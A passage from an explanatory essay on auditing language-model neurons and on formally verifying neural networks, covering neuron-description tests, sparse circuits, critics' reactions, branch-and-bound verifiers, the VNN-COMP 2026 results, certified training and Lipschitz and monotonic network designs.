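This step could miss neurons that do two things at once. Each time a neuron is active, it adds a multiple of the same output weights to the residual stream. Those weights might push towards both "French" and "chemistry", whatever the text is about. Sorting the neuron's activations into groups wouldn't separate the two effects, because both are present in every group. In November 2026, researchers in the Anthropic Fellows programme studied neurons that contribute two unrelated concepts at once. An auditor should therefore check what a neuron's output does as well as when the neuron is active.

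AI agents then run experiments on each neuron and describe its behaviour in ordinary language. The researchers test each description in three ways.

In the detection test, a second model reads the description and predicts whether the neuron will be active somewhere in a passage. It was right 95% of the time when the passages that didn't activate the neuron were random text. This test is fairly easy because almost all random passages are unrelated to Colorado. A harder test would use passages about Utah or Wyoming instead.

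Accuracy can also mislead when a neuron is rarely active. Suppose a neuron is active in one passage out of 1,000, and the judge has a 5% error rate whether or not the neuron is active. In 1,000 passages, the judge would usually find the one real case but also raise about 50 false alarms. A description this accurate would tell a reviewer roughly what the neuron is for, but it would be a poor way to detect a rare event.

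Simulation is a more demanding test. The judge model predicts the neuron's activation token by token, and the researchers run the network with the predicted values in place of the real ones. They then compare the resulting damage with the damage from ablating the neuron. In passages where the neuron is highly active, the simulated values undid 73% of the damage that could be undone. For example, if ablation raised the loss by 0.10 nats and the best possible substitute could recover 0.08, simulation would recover about 0.058. The descriptions therefore capture much of what matters about a neuron's strong activations, but miss a substantial part.

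Finally, a model uses the description to write new text that should activate the neuron. Some of this text activated neurons more strongly than anything in a collection of 10 billion tokens. An arbitrary summary of the top examples probably couldn't do that, so this is good evidence that the descriptions generalize. But it only shows that the description identifies one cause of high activation, and there may be others that nobody has thought to test.

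### Finding the neurons behind one behaviour

A reviewer often wants to know how a network produces a particular behaviour, which may not require a description of every neuron. In *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis*, Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026) looked for the neurons that make a verb agree with its subject. For example, after "The athlete that the managers", the model should give "like" a higher score than "likes". They measured the difference between the two scores in Llama 3.1 8B, which has about 459,000 neurons.

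To find the important neurons, they compared each sentence with a version in which the subject's number was different. They multiplied the change in each neuron's activation by an estimate of how strongly that neuron affects the score, and kept the neurons with the largest products. Then they tested the resulting circuit on new sentences, with two measures based on the same formula:

(S − S₀) / (S₁ − S₀)

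Here S₁ is the score of the whole model, and S₀ is the score with every neuron fixed at its average activation. For faithfulness, S is the score when only the neurons outside the circuit are fixed, and the result should be close to 1. For completeness, S is the score when only the neurons inside the circuit are fixed, and the result should be close to 0. If S₁ is 4 and S₀ is 0, a circuit that scores 3.8 by itself has a faithfulness of 0.95. If the score drops to 0.2 without the circuit, the circuit's completeness is 0.05. Completeness is important because a circuit can be sufficient for a behaviour that other parts of the network can also produce.

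Circuits of about 100 neurons were enough to control the choice of verb, and circuits of about 200 scored nearly perfectly on both measures. This was about as good as circuits built from sparse autoencoder features. Neurons had looked much worse in earlier comparisons because researchers had measured the MLP block's output, after its last dense layer had mixed the neurons together. Circuits built from the neurons themselves were about 100 times smaller than circuits built from that output.

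Arora and colleagues also studied questions that require the model to identify a city's state and then that state's capital. Small groups of neurons carried out individual steps, such as finding the state, and changing their activations changed the answer. Neurons have a clear advantage over a replacement network here because they are part of the model being studied, so there is no reconstruction error to account for.

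These experiments show that a few neurons can control a behaviour the researchers have already defined. They don't show that each of those neurons has only one meaning, or that the same neurons control the behaviour in every context. Attention keeps working normally in the tests, so the neurons are only part of the explanation.

### How the number of neurons grows with model size

Tigges and colleagues measured sparsity in a single model. *LLMs are not already clean, part 1* (inneratom-ai, 2026) repeated the measurement on 23 open models with 270 million to 35 billion parameters. It fixed the permitted rise in loss at 2.9%, rather than the number of neurons, and counted how many neurons each model needed on each token.

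In Gemma 3, the share of neurons needed falls from 37.9% in the smallest model to 21.5% in the largest. But the largest model has 36 times as many neurons, so the number needed still rises about twentyfold. Three other model families without mixture-of-experts layers show the same pattern, although the increase varies a lot.

| Family | Parameters | Neurons needed per token | Increase |
|---|---|---|---|
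| Gemma 3 | 270 million to 27 billion | 14,000 to 286,000 | 20.5 times |
| Qwen3 | 0.6 to 14 billion | 31,000 to 187,000 | 6.1 times |
| OLMo | 1 to 7 billion | 45,000 to 105,000 | 2.3 times |
| Granite | 2 to 8 billion | 121,000 to 170,000 | 1.4 times |

The largest Gemma model needs fewer neurons per million parameters than the smallest, about 11 instead of 52, but explaining one token still takes more work in total. At ten seconds each, a reviewer would need almost 800 hours to go through the 286,000 neurons for a single token. Software could do most of this reading, but the reviewer would then have to trust its summary.

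This is compatible with the circuits of 100 neurons. Arora and colleagues asked which neurons determine whether a verb is singular or plural, while inneratom-ai asked how many neurons are needed to keep the model's whole prediction nearly unchanged. A reviewer with a specific question may need to examine only a small circuit, but giving a complete account of the model's behaviour is a far larger task, even if every neuron is readable.

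The 92.2% figure excludes a shared expert that processes every token, which Goodfire left untouched. If its neurons are counted, the model keeps about 18% of its active neurons instead of 7.8%. When all the neurons are ranked together, keeping 12% is enough to stay within the same limit.

The router may also make experts' neurons look more selective than they are, because a neuron that receives only the tokens sent to its expert will respond to a narrower range of text. In two other mixture-of-experts models, inneratom-ai grouped the same tokens with a standard clustering method instead of the router, and the neurons looked almost as selective. It isn't clear whether this applies to the model Goodfire audited, where the choice of expert depends much less on what the token is.

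### What the critics dispute

The essay attracted both strong praise and strong criticism. According to *Media Monitor* (2026), MIT Technology Review's report *"We were looking at it wrong"* includes three sceptical reactions. Chris Potts of Stanford University said the essay was little more than a hunch and didn't make the underlying problems easier. Jacob Hilton of the Alignment Research Center said that people understand less than 0.01% of a leading model's workings, and objected that the essay gives the public an unrealistic picture. Neel Nanda of Google DeepMind found the work interesting but didn't think it significantly changed the overall outlook for interpretability.

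Potts's first objection is weaker now that the companion paper has appeared. Tigges and colleagues have since tested their descriptions, and the results are better than one would expect if neurons were arbitrary mixtures. But Goodfire's own researchers ran the tests, and they covered one model. The tests also don't directly measure the claim that 90% of poles have one main job, which inneratom-ai plans to test in a separate labelling study.

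Hilton's 0.01% and Cammarata's 90% measure different things, so they don't contradict each other. Someone could label every part of a machine sensibly without knowing how the parts work together. The Alignment Research Center also has an unusually demanding standard for understanding a network. Its *Competing with sampling* describes the aim as an explanation that an algorithm can use to estimate a network's behaviour, even if the explanation is as large as the network and no human can follow it. English descriptions of neurons contribute little to that goal, however accurate. Hilton may have had a similar standard in mind.

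Nanda seems to disagree partly about the word "readable". IBTimes UK's *Neural Networks Are 'Already Clean' Says the Researcher Who Helped Prove AI* (2026) reports that he thinks the essay stretches the word too far. His team had announced in *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* (2025) that it was moving from ambitious attempts to reverse-engineer networks to methods that solve specific safety problems directly. By that standard, readable neurons are valuable only if they help solve such a problem.

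Cammarata agrees that the findings are not a full solution and that it is unclear how much combinations of neurons matter. The audits also cover only the MLP blocks. In The Cognitive Revolution's *Thinking in Silico*, Dan Balsam, Goodfire's chief technology officer, describes MLP blocks as already fairly sparse and tractable, but he expects researchers to need other tools for attention and the residual stream. Features may overlap in the residual stream even if each neuron represents only one feature.

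The evidence seems good enough to reject the assumption that neurons in language models are usually arbitrary mixtures, but it doesn't yet support the stronger claim that a person can understand a large model by reading its neurons.

### Running an audit for a safety review

The choice of text may matter more than any other part of the audit. *Datasets Determine the Difficulty of Interpretability* (testingthewaters, 2026) argues that an explanation should predict behaviour in new situations, since interpretability is partly meant to discover problems before they occur. The post suggests testing neuron descriptions on jailbreaks, system prompts, gibberish, tokens that cause models to malfunction, and patterns that the model has to learn from the prompt. It also proposes that, at minimum, an explanation should predict the model's behaviour better than reading the prompt does.

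A builder can start with a random sample of neurons from every layer. If 30 out of 1,000 sampled poles can't be described, the share of such poles in the whole network is probably between 2% and 4%. The sample shows whether the neurons are generally readable, but it will almost certainly miss a handful of neurons that control a rare, dangerous behaviour. To find those, the builder needs examples of the behaviour and a method like that of Arora and colleagues, which ranks neurons by their effect on it.

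The builder should then test the descriptions on text that wasn't used to write them, including near misses. The builder should also put some random directions through the same process, as Tigges and colleagues do. If their descriptions score nearly as well, the scores give little information about neurons. For the important neurons, the builder should replace the real activations with simulated ones on the unusual texts, and report the worst results along with the average.

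If the bank's reviewer wants to know whether neuron 212 acts as a stand-in for ethnicity, such an audit may be enough, and the bank can keep its existing network. The builder has a concrete reason to impose more structure if the descriptions work on ordinary applications but fail on unusual ones, or if nobody can describe the neurons with the largest effect.

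## Finding what blocks a proof about a dense network

To settle the bank's question about income, the reviewer needs a verifier, a program that searches for a proof that no applicant breaks the rule. The search can fail because the network has too many cases to check or because the verifier's estimates of the output are too loose. For a language model, the first obstacle is often stating the property to be proved.

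### Writing the property down

A property consists of a set of inputs and a condition that the output must meet for all of them. The verifier searches for a counterexample, an input in the set whose output breaks the condition. If it finds one, anyone can check it by running the network on that input. If it proves there is none, the property holds. If it runs out of time, we still don't know whether the property holds.

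The most common property is local robustness. The input set contains every image that differs from a given photo by at most a small amount in each pixel, and the condition is that the correct label keeps the highest score.

The bank's property compares two applicants, so the verifier needs two copies of the network, which doubles the number of neurons in the problem. Suppose the network gives applicant x the score f(x), and the bank accepts scores of at least 0. A counterexample is a pair of applicants, x and x′, who are identical except that x′ has a higher income, with f(x) ≥ 0 and f(x′) < 0.

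Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues (2026) report in *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)* that the standard language for writing properties could not describe several copies of a network until a new version came out in 2026. That year's competition included 50 monotonicity properties for aircraft collision-avoidance networks, the same kind of property as the bank's. Verifiers refuted all 50, so a builder shouldn't expect ordinary training to produce such a property.

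### Why the general problem is hard

*Reluplex* (Katz, Barrett and colleagues, 2017) proved that deciding whether a counterexample exists is NP-complete for ReLU networks. This means that a proposed counterexample is quick to check, by running the network once, and that the problem is at least as hard as every other problem whose solutions are quick to check. No known algorithm solves every instance of an NP-complete problem in time polynomial in its size, and most computer scientists believe none exists.

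The proof turns logic puzzles into networks. In the puzzle known as 3-SAT, one has to choose on-or-off values that satisfy a list of clauses such as "A or B or not C". A single neuron can check this clause:

1 − ReLU(1 − (A + B + (1 − C)))

The result is 1 if at least one of the three terms is 1, and 0 if all of them are 0. The network adds up the results for n clauses, and the total is n only if the chosen values satisfy every clause. A verifier that can tell whether the output ever reaches n can therefore solve the puzzle. (A few extra neurons keep the inputs close to 0 or 1.)

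Making the network shallower doesn't remove the difficulty. *Reachability Is NP-Complete Even for the Simplest Neural Networks* (2021) shows that reachability is NP-hard even for networks with one layer. Its expanded version, *Reachability In Simple Neural Networks* (2022), also closes a gap in the original argument, which had not ruled out counterexamples with too many digits to check quickly.

But NP-completeness describes the worst case. Some networks are probably very hard to verify, though one trained to score loans may not be among them. Katz and colleagues often found that fixing the states of about 10% of the neurons determined the states of all the others. Even networks built from logic puzzles are manageable if they are small enough. The 2026 competition had 100 of them, with up to 100 variables each, and four verifiers solved every one.

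### Unstable neurons

A ReLU neuron is off when its weighted sum is negative and on otherwise. Once every neuron's state is fixed, the network reduces to one linear formula, which is easy to check. The trouble is that N neurons can have up to 2^N combinations of states, as *Learning to Split* (2025) points out. For 300 neurons that is about 2 × 10^90, and for the 16,384 neurons of the MLP block in the first section, the number has nearly 5,000 digits.

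However, many neurons never change state over the input set. For example, suppose a neuron has input weights 2 and −1 and bias 1. If both inputs lie between 0 and 1, the sum lies between 0 and 3, so the neuron is always on. If both inputs lie between −1 and 1, the sum lies between −2 and 4, so the neuron can be on or off, and researchers call it unstable.

Each unstable neuron can double the number of cases, while stable neurons add none. A larger input set usually makes more neurons unstable, so the same network can be easy to verify for small changes to one photo but infeasible to verify for all photos.

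### How interval bounds go wrong

To find out which neurons are unstable, the verifier needs bounds on each neuron's sum. The fastest method, interval arithmetic, passes a lower and an upper bound through the network layer by layer. The resulting ranges contain every value that can occur, but they are often wider than necessary.

Consider a network with one input and two neurons:

y = ReLU(x) + ReLU(−x), for x between −1 and 1

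Each neuron's output lies between 0 and 1, so interval arithmetic gives an upper bound of 2 for y. The true maximum is 1, because x can't be 1 and −1 at the same time. The interval bound is therefore too loose to prove that y never exceeds 1.5.

Splitting on the sign of x fixes this. When x is between 0 and 1, the second neuron is off and y = x, which is at most 1. When x is between −1 and 0, the first neuron is off and y = −x, which is also at most 1. These two cases cover the whole input set, so y is at most 1.

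Errors of this kind grow quickly in wide, deep networks. For example, a dense layer with 4,096 inputs and 4,096 outputs can rotate its input using only weights of 1/64 and −1/64, and a second layer can rotate it back. If the biases keep every neuron on and each input can vary by 0.01 in either direction, the final outputs also vary by 0.01.

In interval arithmetic, each output of the first layer is a sum of 4,096 terms that each vary by 0.01/64, so it varies by 0.64. This is correct for any one output, but the outputs share their inputs and can't all reach their extremes together. The interval calculation for the second layer doesn't account for this, so it gives a variation of about 41, which is 4,096 times too large. Each further layer of this kind would multiply the calculated variation by another 64, the square root of the layer's width.

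*Understanding Certified Training with Interval Bound Propagation* (2023) found a similar pattern in a real image classifier with random starting weights, where the tightness of interval bounds fell polynomially with width and exponentially with depth. Loose bounds also create extra cases for the verifier to check. If a neuron's sum actually lies between 1 and 2 but the computed interval runs from −40 to 43, the verifier has to treat a stable neuron as unstable.

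### Linear relaxation and branch-and-bound

Linear relaxation gives tighter bounds because it keeps track of how neurons depend on their shared inputs. It encloses each unstable neuron between two straight lines. If the neuron's sum z lies between l and u, with l negative and u positive, then

αz ≤ ReLU(z) ≤ u(z − l)/(u − l)

where α can be any number from 0 to 1. In the two-neuron example, the upper lines are (x + 1)/2 and (1 − x)/2. They add up to exactly 1, so relaxation proves that y is at most 1 without any splitting.

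It isn't always this successful. Suppose two identical neurons have opposite output weights, so y = ReLU(x) − ReLU(x). The output is always 0, but the lines only show that it is at most (x + 1)/2 − αx. Even the best choice, α = 1/2, gives a bound of 0.5. As before, splitting on the sign of x gives the exact answer.

Most modern verifiers combine bounds with splitting, as *Incremental Neural Network Verification via Learned Conflicts* (2026) describes. The method is called branch-and-bound. *Branch and Bound for Piecewise Linear Neural Network Verification* (2019) presents it as a search for the smallest margin, meaning the distance between the output and a violation:

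1. Compute a lower bound on the margin over the whole input set. If it is positive, the property holds.
2. Otherwise, search for an input with a negative margin. Any such input is a counterexample.
3. If neither step settles the question, choose an unstable neuron and treat "on" and "off" as separate problems. Repeat the steps for each, and drop any problem whose lower bound is positive.

In the first example, the margin for proving that y is at most 1.5 is 1.5 − y. Its interval lower bound is −0.5 before the split and 0.5 in both halves afterwards, so one split completes the proof.

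A verifier can also split the range of an input, as *A Unified View of Piecewise Linear Neural Network Verification* (2017) proposed. This suits a network with five inputs, but for images with thousands of pixels, splitting neurons is far more efficient, according to *Complete Verification via Multi-Neuron Relaxation Guided Branch-and-Bound* (2022).

Older verifiers used slow linear-programming software to solve the problems created by each split. *Beta-CROWN* (Wang, Zhang and Xu, 2021) included the splits in the relaxation itself, which runs in parallel on a graphics processor. This method was up to 1,000 times faster and is now part of α,β-CROWN, the verifier that won the 2026 competition.

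### The aircraft networks

The classic case is ACAS Xu, a collision-avoidance system for unmanned aircraft. Its developers had used a lookup table of over 2 gigabytes, which might not fit on certified aircraft hardware, and explored replacing it with 45 dense networks that together take up less than 3 megabytes. Each network has five inputs (the distance to the other aircraft, two angles and two speeds), 300 ReLU neurons in six hidden layers and about 13,000 weights. It scores five advisories (clear of conflict, and a weak or strong turn to the left or right), and the system issues the one with the lowest score.

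Katz and colleagues wrote ten properties for these networks. Property 3 covers cases where the other aircraft is 1,500 to 1,800 feet away, within about 3.4 degrees of straight ahead, and approaching, with both aircraft above a given speed. In these cases, "clear of conflict" must not have the lowest score. The table gives their results for six of the properties.

| Property | Networks | Result in 2017 | Total time |
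|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Score for "clear" stays below a limit if the other aircraft is distant and much slower | 45 | Proved for 41, timed out on 4 | 110 hours |
| 3. Never "clear" if an aircraft ahead is approaching | 42 | Proved for all | 7.8 hours |
| 4. Never "clear" if an aircraft ahead is moving away more slowly | 42 | Proved for all | 3.5 hours |
| 6. "Clear" if the other aircraft is far enough away | 1 | Proved | 50 hours |
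| 7. No strong turn if vertical separation is large | 1 | Timed out | – |
| 8. "Clear" or "weak left" if separation is large and the last advisory was "weak left" | 1 | Refuted | 11 hours |

The counterexample to property 8 confirmed a disagreement between the network and the lookup table that had also appeared in simulations. The researchers said retraining would address it.

In 2026 three verifiers settled all 186 combinations of property and network in the competition, within a limit of 116 seconds each. One of them, PyRAT, proved property 1 for all 45 networks in under three seconds each. α,β-CROWN found a counterexample to property 7 in 0.4 seconds. Faster hardware explains some of this progress, but better bounds and splitting also contributed.

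These proofs cover one advisory at a time, but whether two aircraft collide depends on a series of advisories and on how the aircraft move between them. Sasaki and colleagues report on ARCH-COMP 2026, a separate competition for such closed-loop problems.

### What verifiers could handle in 2026

Eleven teams entered VNN-COMP 2026, up from eight the year before (Kaulen, Ladner and colleagues, 2025, *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)*). The main track had 24 benchmarks and 3,373 problems. α,β-CROWN solved 3,164 of the problems, or 94%, proving 1,982 properties and refuting 1,182. Vibecheck, which two researchers built in two months with an AI coding agent, came second with 3,108.

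| Benchmark | Weights per network | Problems | Solved by α,β-CROWN |
|---|---|---|---|
| safeNLP (sentences) | 4,000 | 1,080 | 100% |
| ACAS Xu (aircraft) | 13,000 | 186 | 100% |
| ViT (images, small transformers) | 68,000 to 76,000 | 200 | 61.5% |
| CORA (images, dense layers) | 575,000 to 1.1 million | 180 | 84.4% |
| CIFAR-100 (images) | 2.5 to 3.8 million | 200 | 80% |
| VGG-16 (images) | 138 million | 18 | 100% |

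The number of weights evidently doesn't predict difficulty well. VGG-16 is about 2,000 times larger than the transformers, but its 18 problems concern small changes to individual photos, sometimes to a single pixel. The transformers contain operations that are harder to bound than ReLU. Their benchmark also leaves out problems that simple relaxation can solve, so the 61.5% understates how often verification succeeds on these networks.

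The competition also included SuperSimple, a deliberately basic verifier that uses relaxation without splitting. It found 1,007 counterexamples, not far behind the winner, but proved only 544 properties. These results somewhat understate how well relaxation works, because several benchmarks exclude the problems it handles well. Still, they suggest that finding violations is often easy and that most of the difficulty is in proving there are none.

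A reviewer should also ask whether the verifier is correct. Eight of the 13 tools gave at least one answer that the organizers counted as incorrect, and the winner gave one. One tool, ACT, reported proofs for all 200 transformer problems, far more than any other tool, but it made ten errors on other benchmarks. Its transformer proofs may be correct, but the competition can't confirm them. The organizers can catch a false proof only if another tool finds a counterexample, and the transformer benchmark was filtered to remove most problems with easily found counterexamples.

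Many verifiers treat the network's arithmetic as exact, but the deployed network rounds at every step, so a property that holds by a tiny margin in the proof might fail in practice. In the long term, the organizers want verifiers to produce proofs that a separate program can check.

### The distance to a language model

VGG-16 has about as many weights as the single MLP block described in the first section. Qwen3-32B, which Cammarata audited, has about 230 times as many. For a 1,000-token prompt, a verifier has to bound 1.6 billion activations of the model's MLP neurons. The Swish function in gated blocks makes this harder because it is curved everywhere. No finite number of on-or-off cases makes the network linear, so the verifier has to split the range of each sum fed into Swish into smaller and smaller pieces.

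*Certified Mechanistic Interpretability* (2026) tried to verify the next token predicted by GPT-2, which has 124 million weights. Each certificate covers tiny changes to the numbers that represent a particular prompt, a neighbourhood that probably contains no other real sentence. The method multiplies its error estimates by a safety factor. With a factor of 1.5, sampling exposed some false certificates. With a factor of 2, it found none in 450 tests, which is useful evidence but not a proof. The larger factor also reduced the share of certified cases from 54% to 40% at one radius.

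### Why "safe behaviour" is hard to specify

A faster verifier would still need a property to prove. The safeNLP benchmark is an attempt to write such properties for text. In one of its datasets, the task is to detect when a user asks whether they are talking to a robot, since a chatbot may be legally required to answer truthfully. A language model converts each sentence into a list of 30 numbers, and a small dense network classifies the list. The researchers generate paraphrases of a question, treat each paraphrase's list as a point, and draw the smallest box that contains all the points. The property is that the network classifies every point in the box correctly.

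The winning verifier proved this for 418 boxes and refuted it for 662. But a point in a box may not correspond to any sentence, so a refutation doesn't necessarily reveal a question that the classifier gets wrong. A paraphrase that nobody generated may also fall outside the box, where the proof doesn't apply. And the proof covers only the small classifier, not the language model that produced the numbers or what the chatbot says next.

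The output is no easier to specify. A language model's last layer gives scores for the next token, but harm usually depends on the whole answer and on what someone does with it. A builder could train a second network to score whole answers and require the score to stay above a threshold. The combined network would then have a precise property to prove, but a proof would only show that the score stays above the threshold, and the score could be wrong.

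Experts can get a specification wrong even for a network with only five inputs. Property 2 of ACAS Xu required that "clear of conflict" never get the worst score when the other aircraft is distant and much slower. Katz and colleagues found violations in 35 networks, but the behaviour was later judged acceptable because the networks strongly favour repeating the previous advisory.

### Locating the obstacle in a particular network

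A builder should start by searching for counterexamples, because the search takes little compute and often finds one. If it finds none, the builder should compute relaxed bounds and compare them with the outputs on a large sample of inputs. Suppose the bank's sampled scores range from −3 to 4 but the computed bounds run from −500 to 600. This gap suggests that loose bounds are a large part of the problem, although a sample can miss extreme outputs.

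The builder should also count the unstable neurons and repeat the count on smaller input sets. If the proof succeeds for applicants aged 30 to 40 but not for those aged 18 to 90, proving the property separately for each age band may be enough. If thousands of neurons remain unstable even in narrow bands, the builder will probably need a network whose structure makes the proof easier. If the bank's staff look at a counterexample and decide the refusal was reasonable, they need to rewrite the property before anyone changes the network.

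## Choosing structures that make proofs cheaper

If a verifier can't finish a proof about an existing network, the builder can train a new one to be easier to verify. Some training methods only make this more likely, so a verifier still has to check the result. A builder can also constrain the weights or layout so that every possible outcome of training has the required property. This gives a stronger guarantee, but it rules out some functions that the network might need to learn.

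### Fewer unstable neurons

To reduce the number of unstable neurons, which can be on or off within the input set, Xiao, Tjeng and colleagues (2018), in *Training for Faster Adversarial Robustness Verification via Inducing ReLU Stability*, added a penalty to the training loss for every neuron:

penalty = −tanh(1 + l × u)

Here l and u are the lower and upper bounds on the neuron's weighted sum, and tanh is an S-shaped curve that runs from −1 to 1. If the sum lies between −2 and 3, then l × u is −6 and the penalty is almost 1. If it lies between 1 and 3, l × u is 3 and the penalty is almost −1. Training therefore favours neurons that stay on or stay off. The bounds come from interval arithmetic, so the penalty covers every unstable neuron.

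The researchers also reduced the number of nonzero weights, which simplifies the equations the verifier has to solve and may make a network easier to understand. They tested each step on MNIST, a collection of handwritten digits. The verifier had to prove that the network would still recognize a digit if every pixel changed by up to 10% of the brightness range. They trained every network adversarially, by searching for small changes to the images that fooled it and training it on the changed images. Each row of the table adds one step to the row above.

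| Training | Test accuracy | Proved robust | Average time per image |
|---|---|---|---|
| Adversarial training | 99.17% | 19% | 2,970 seconds |
| Penalty on the size of weights | 99.00% | 82.17% | 22 seconds |
| Weights below 0.001 set to zero | 98.99% | 89.13% | 12 seconds |
| Neurons that rarely switch replaced | 98.94% | 91.58% | 6.4 seconds |
| Stability penalty | 98.68% | 94.33% | 0.49 seconds |

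The time limit for verification was an hour per image for the first network and two minutes per image for the others. The whole sequence lowered accuracy by half a percentage point. The stability penalty alone made verification 13 times faster here, and 4 to 13 times faster across three sizes of pixel change.

Results were weaker on CIFAR-10, a set of small photos in ten categories, where the speed-up was only 1.6 to 3.7 times. When each pixel could change by up to 8 of 255 brightness steps, the penalty raised the share of images proved robust from 7% to 20% but lowered accuracy from 51% to 40%.

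Making the network larger can also cancel the penalty's benefit. In the hardest MNIST test, a larger network with the same penalty was slightly more accurate than the smaller one, but the verifier proved robustness for only 60% of images, compared with 81% for the smaller network, presumably because it ran out of time more often. The penalty also makes neurons stable only over the input sets used in training. To help with the bank's question, the builder would have to compute the bounds over ranges of applicants instead of over small changes to one applicant.

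### Certified training

Certified training runs a fast, simple verifier during training. For each training image, interval arithmetic gives a range for every score. The loss then uses the lowest possible score for the correct label and the highest possible score for each of the others. Suppose a network scores a cat photo 4 for "cat" and 2 for "dog", with ranges of 2 to 6 and 1 to 3. In the worst case, "cat" scores 2 and "dog" scores 3, so the loss treats the photo as misclassified. Training can fix this by moving the ranges apart or narrowing them.

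This kind of training finds weights for which interval bounds are much tighter than in an ordinary network. De Palma (2026), in *Learning Better Certified Models from Empirically-Robust Teachers*, notes that the loosest bounds have even worked best in training, because they change more smoothly as the weights change. Since networks trained on bounds alone are not very accurate, recent methods mix two losses:

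loss = α × (loss from the bounds) + (1 − α) × (loss from an attack)

Raising α makes the network easier to verify but usually less accurate. After training, a full verifier checks the network. De Palma improved one such method by also training the network to match the internal activations of a "teacher", a network of the same design that had only adversarial training.

| Images | Largest change per pixel | Certified training: accuracy | Proved robust | Teacher: accuracy | Proved robust |
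|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 2/255 | 81.6% | 64.4% | 88.2% | 1.2% |
| CIFAR-10 | 8/255 | 55.2% | 35.1% | 78.2% | 0% |
| TinyImageNet | 1/255 | 43.9% | 27.6% | 47.2% | 17.4% |
| ImageNet, 64 × 64 pixels | 1/255 | 28.6% | 14.1% | 40.3% | 0% |

The proofs for the teachers cover only the first 500 test images. For the larger changes to CIFAR-10 photos, the network with certified training is 23 percentage points less accurate than the teacher. It also withstood a strong set of attacks on fewer images, 37% against the teacher's 42%. Because it did worse on both tests, it is worth choosing only if the reviewer needs a proof.

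Progress on these larger changes has been slow. Xiao and colleagues' comparison includes a 2018 network with 54.2% accuracy and 35.2% of images proved robust, almost the same as De Palma's result eight years later, although the 2018 figures are for 500 images and very slightly smaller changes. Kaulen, Shavit and Hoos (2026), in *Rethinking Evaluation Paradigms in IBP-based Certified Training*, gave old and new methods the same tuning budget and found only modest differences between them at this size, but a clear advantage for newer methods on smaller changes.

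They also criticize the common practice of choosing the training settings that do best on the test images. Settings chosen on separate images always gave worse results, so published figures are probably too optimistic. A builder should keep the test images out of tuning and report results for several settings, because a single pair of numbers doesn't show how much accuracy is lost for each extra proof.

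### Limiting how fast the output can change

A network is 1-Lipschitz if its output never moves further than its input:

‖f(x′) − f(x)‖ ≤ ‖x′ − x‖

The double bars stand for ordinary straight-line distance, the square root of the sum of squared differences. A stack of 1-Lipschitz layers is itself 1-Lipschitz. ReLU is 1-Lipschitz because it never increases the difference between two numbers, and a dense layer is 1-Lipschitz if multiplying a vector by its table of weights never makes the vector longer.

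A table's largest singular value is the most it can stretch a vector, and dividing the table by this number lowers that limit to 1. Another option is to allow only rotations and reflections, which preserve every length. *Lipschitz Thinking* (Brau, Piras and colleagues, 2026) describes several ways to do this. A penalty during training only gets the table close to a rotation. A formula that turns any table into a rotation enforces the constraint exactly, as does an optimizer that steps from one rotation to another.

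This constraint gives a guarantee for each decision. Suppose the top score leads the second by m, and someone moves the input by a distance d. Let the top score fall by a and the second rise by b. The output moves no further than the input, so

a² + b² ≤ d²

The lead shrinks by a + b. For a given d, this sum is largest when a and b are equal, which makes it √2 × d. The decision can change only if √2 × d is at least m, so it stays the same at any distance below m/√2. Scores further behind would need an even larger change to take the lead.

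If a network's output can move no farther than its input, and its top score leads the second-highest by m = 1, the two scores would have to move by 0.5 each to tie. The protected distance is therefore √(0.5² + 0.5²) = 1/√2, or about 0.707. In a 32 × 32 colour photo with values between 0 and 1, this could be a change of 0.707 in one value or of about 3/255 in each of the 3,072 values. If the output can move up to L times as far as the input, the protected distance is m/(L√2).

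One run of the network therefore gives both a decision and its guarantee, without any search. A large lead alone guarantees nothing. Brau and colleagues show an ordinary image classifier whose lead of 10.2 on one photo disappeared within a distance of 0.07. For the same photo, a 1-Lipschitz network guaranteed its decision within 0.24, which by the formula requires a lead of only 0.34. Training still has to reward large leads, or the guarantees will be correct but cover only tiny distances.

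In *LipNeXt*, Hu, Hu and Fredrikson (2026) built 1-Lipschitz networks with up to 2 billion parameters. On ImageNet, a set of photos in 1,000 categories, the largest network classified 57.0% of images correctly, and for 41.2% its answer was both correct and guaranteed not to change within a distance of 0.14. The best earlier network, which had 86 million parameters and was trained with extra computer-generated images, reached 52.3% and 40.7%. The much larger network gained almost 5 points of accuracy but only half a point of guaranteed accuracy. Hu and colleagues trained a separate network for a distance of 1, which raised guaranteed accuracy at that distance from 14.2% to 22.4%.

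These percentages aren't comparable with those for certified training. If all the values in a CIFAR-10 photo change by the same amount, a distance of 0.14 allows each to change by less than 1/255. Changing them all by 8/255 would move the photo a distance of 1.74.

Brau and colleagues stress that the guarantee is about stability, so a confidently wrong decision stays wrong throughout the protected distance. The guarantee also depends on having the right value of L. A common method for estimating a table's largest singular value approaches it from below, so stopping early underestimates it. If ten layers each stretch vectors by up to 1.1 instead of 1, the network's L should be about 2.6, and a reported distance of 0.707 should be 0.27.

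Such errors occur in practice. One published program certified 98.42% of MNIST test images within a distance of 1.58, although researchers could find changes within that distance that caused misclassifications. LipNeXt's guarantee also depends on low-precision arithmetic. A reviewer should ask for an upper bound on L computed from the final weights, with rounding errors included.

### Monotonic networks

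The bank can use a monotonic network, whose structure guarantees that a higher income never lowers the score. *Advancing Constrained Monotonic Neural Networks* (2025) describes the simplest way to build one: make every weight zero or positive and use activation functions that never decrease, such as ReLU. A higher income then can't lower any neuron's sum in the first layer, so it can't lower any activation there, and the same is true of each later layer up to the score.

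For an input that should lower the score, such as existing debt, the builder makes the first-layer weights zero or negative. Inputs without a known direction can have first-layer weights of either sign. The reviewer only has to check the signs of the weights.

Monotonicity also makes it easy to find the highest and lowest outputs over a box of inputs. Suppose the output never falls when any input rises, and each input xᵢ lies between lᵢ and uᵢ. Every point x in the box is at least as large as l and at most as large as u in each input, so

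f(l) ≤ f(x) ≤ f(u)

The lowest and highest outputs are therefore at two corners of the box. Take the network f(x₁, x₂) = ReLU(x₁) + 2 ReLU(x₁ + x₂ − 1), with x₁ between 0.2 and 0.6 and x₂ between 0.5 and 0.9. Its lowest output is f(0.2, 0.5) = 0.2 and its highest is f(0.6, 0.9) = 1.6. With 20 inputs, the box has about a million corners, but two evaluations are still enough. If the output is monotonic in some inputs but not others, the verifier can set the monotonic ones to their extreme values and search only over the rest.

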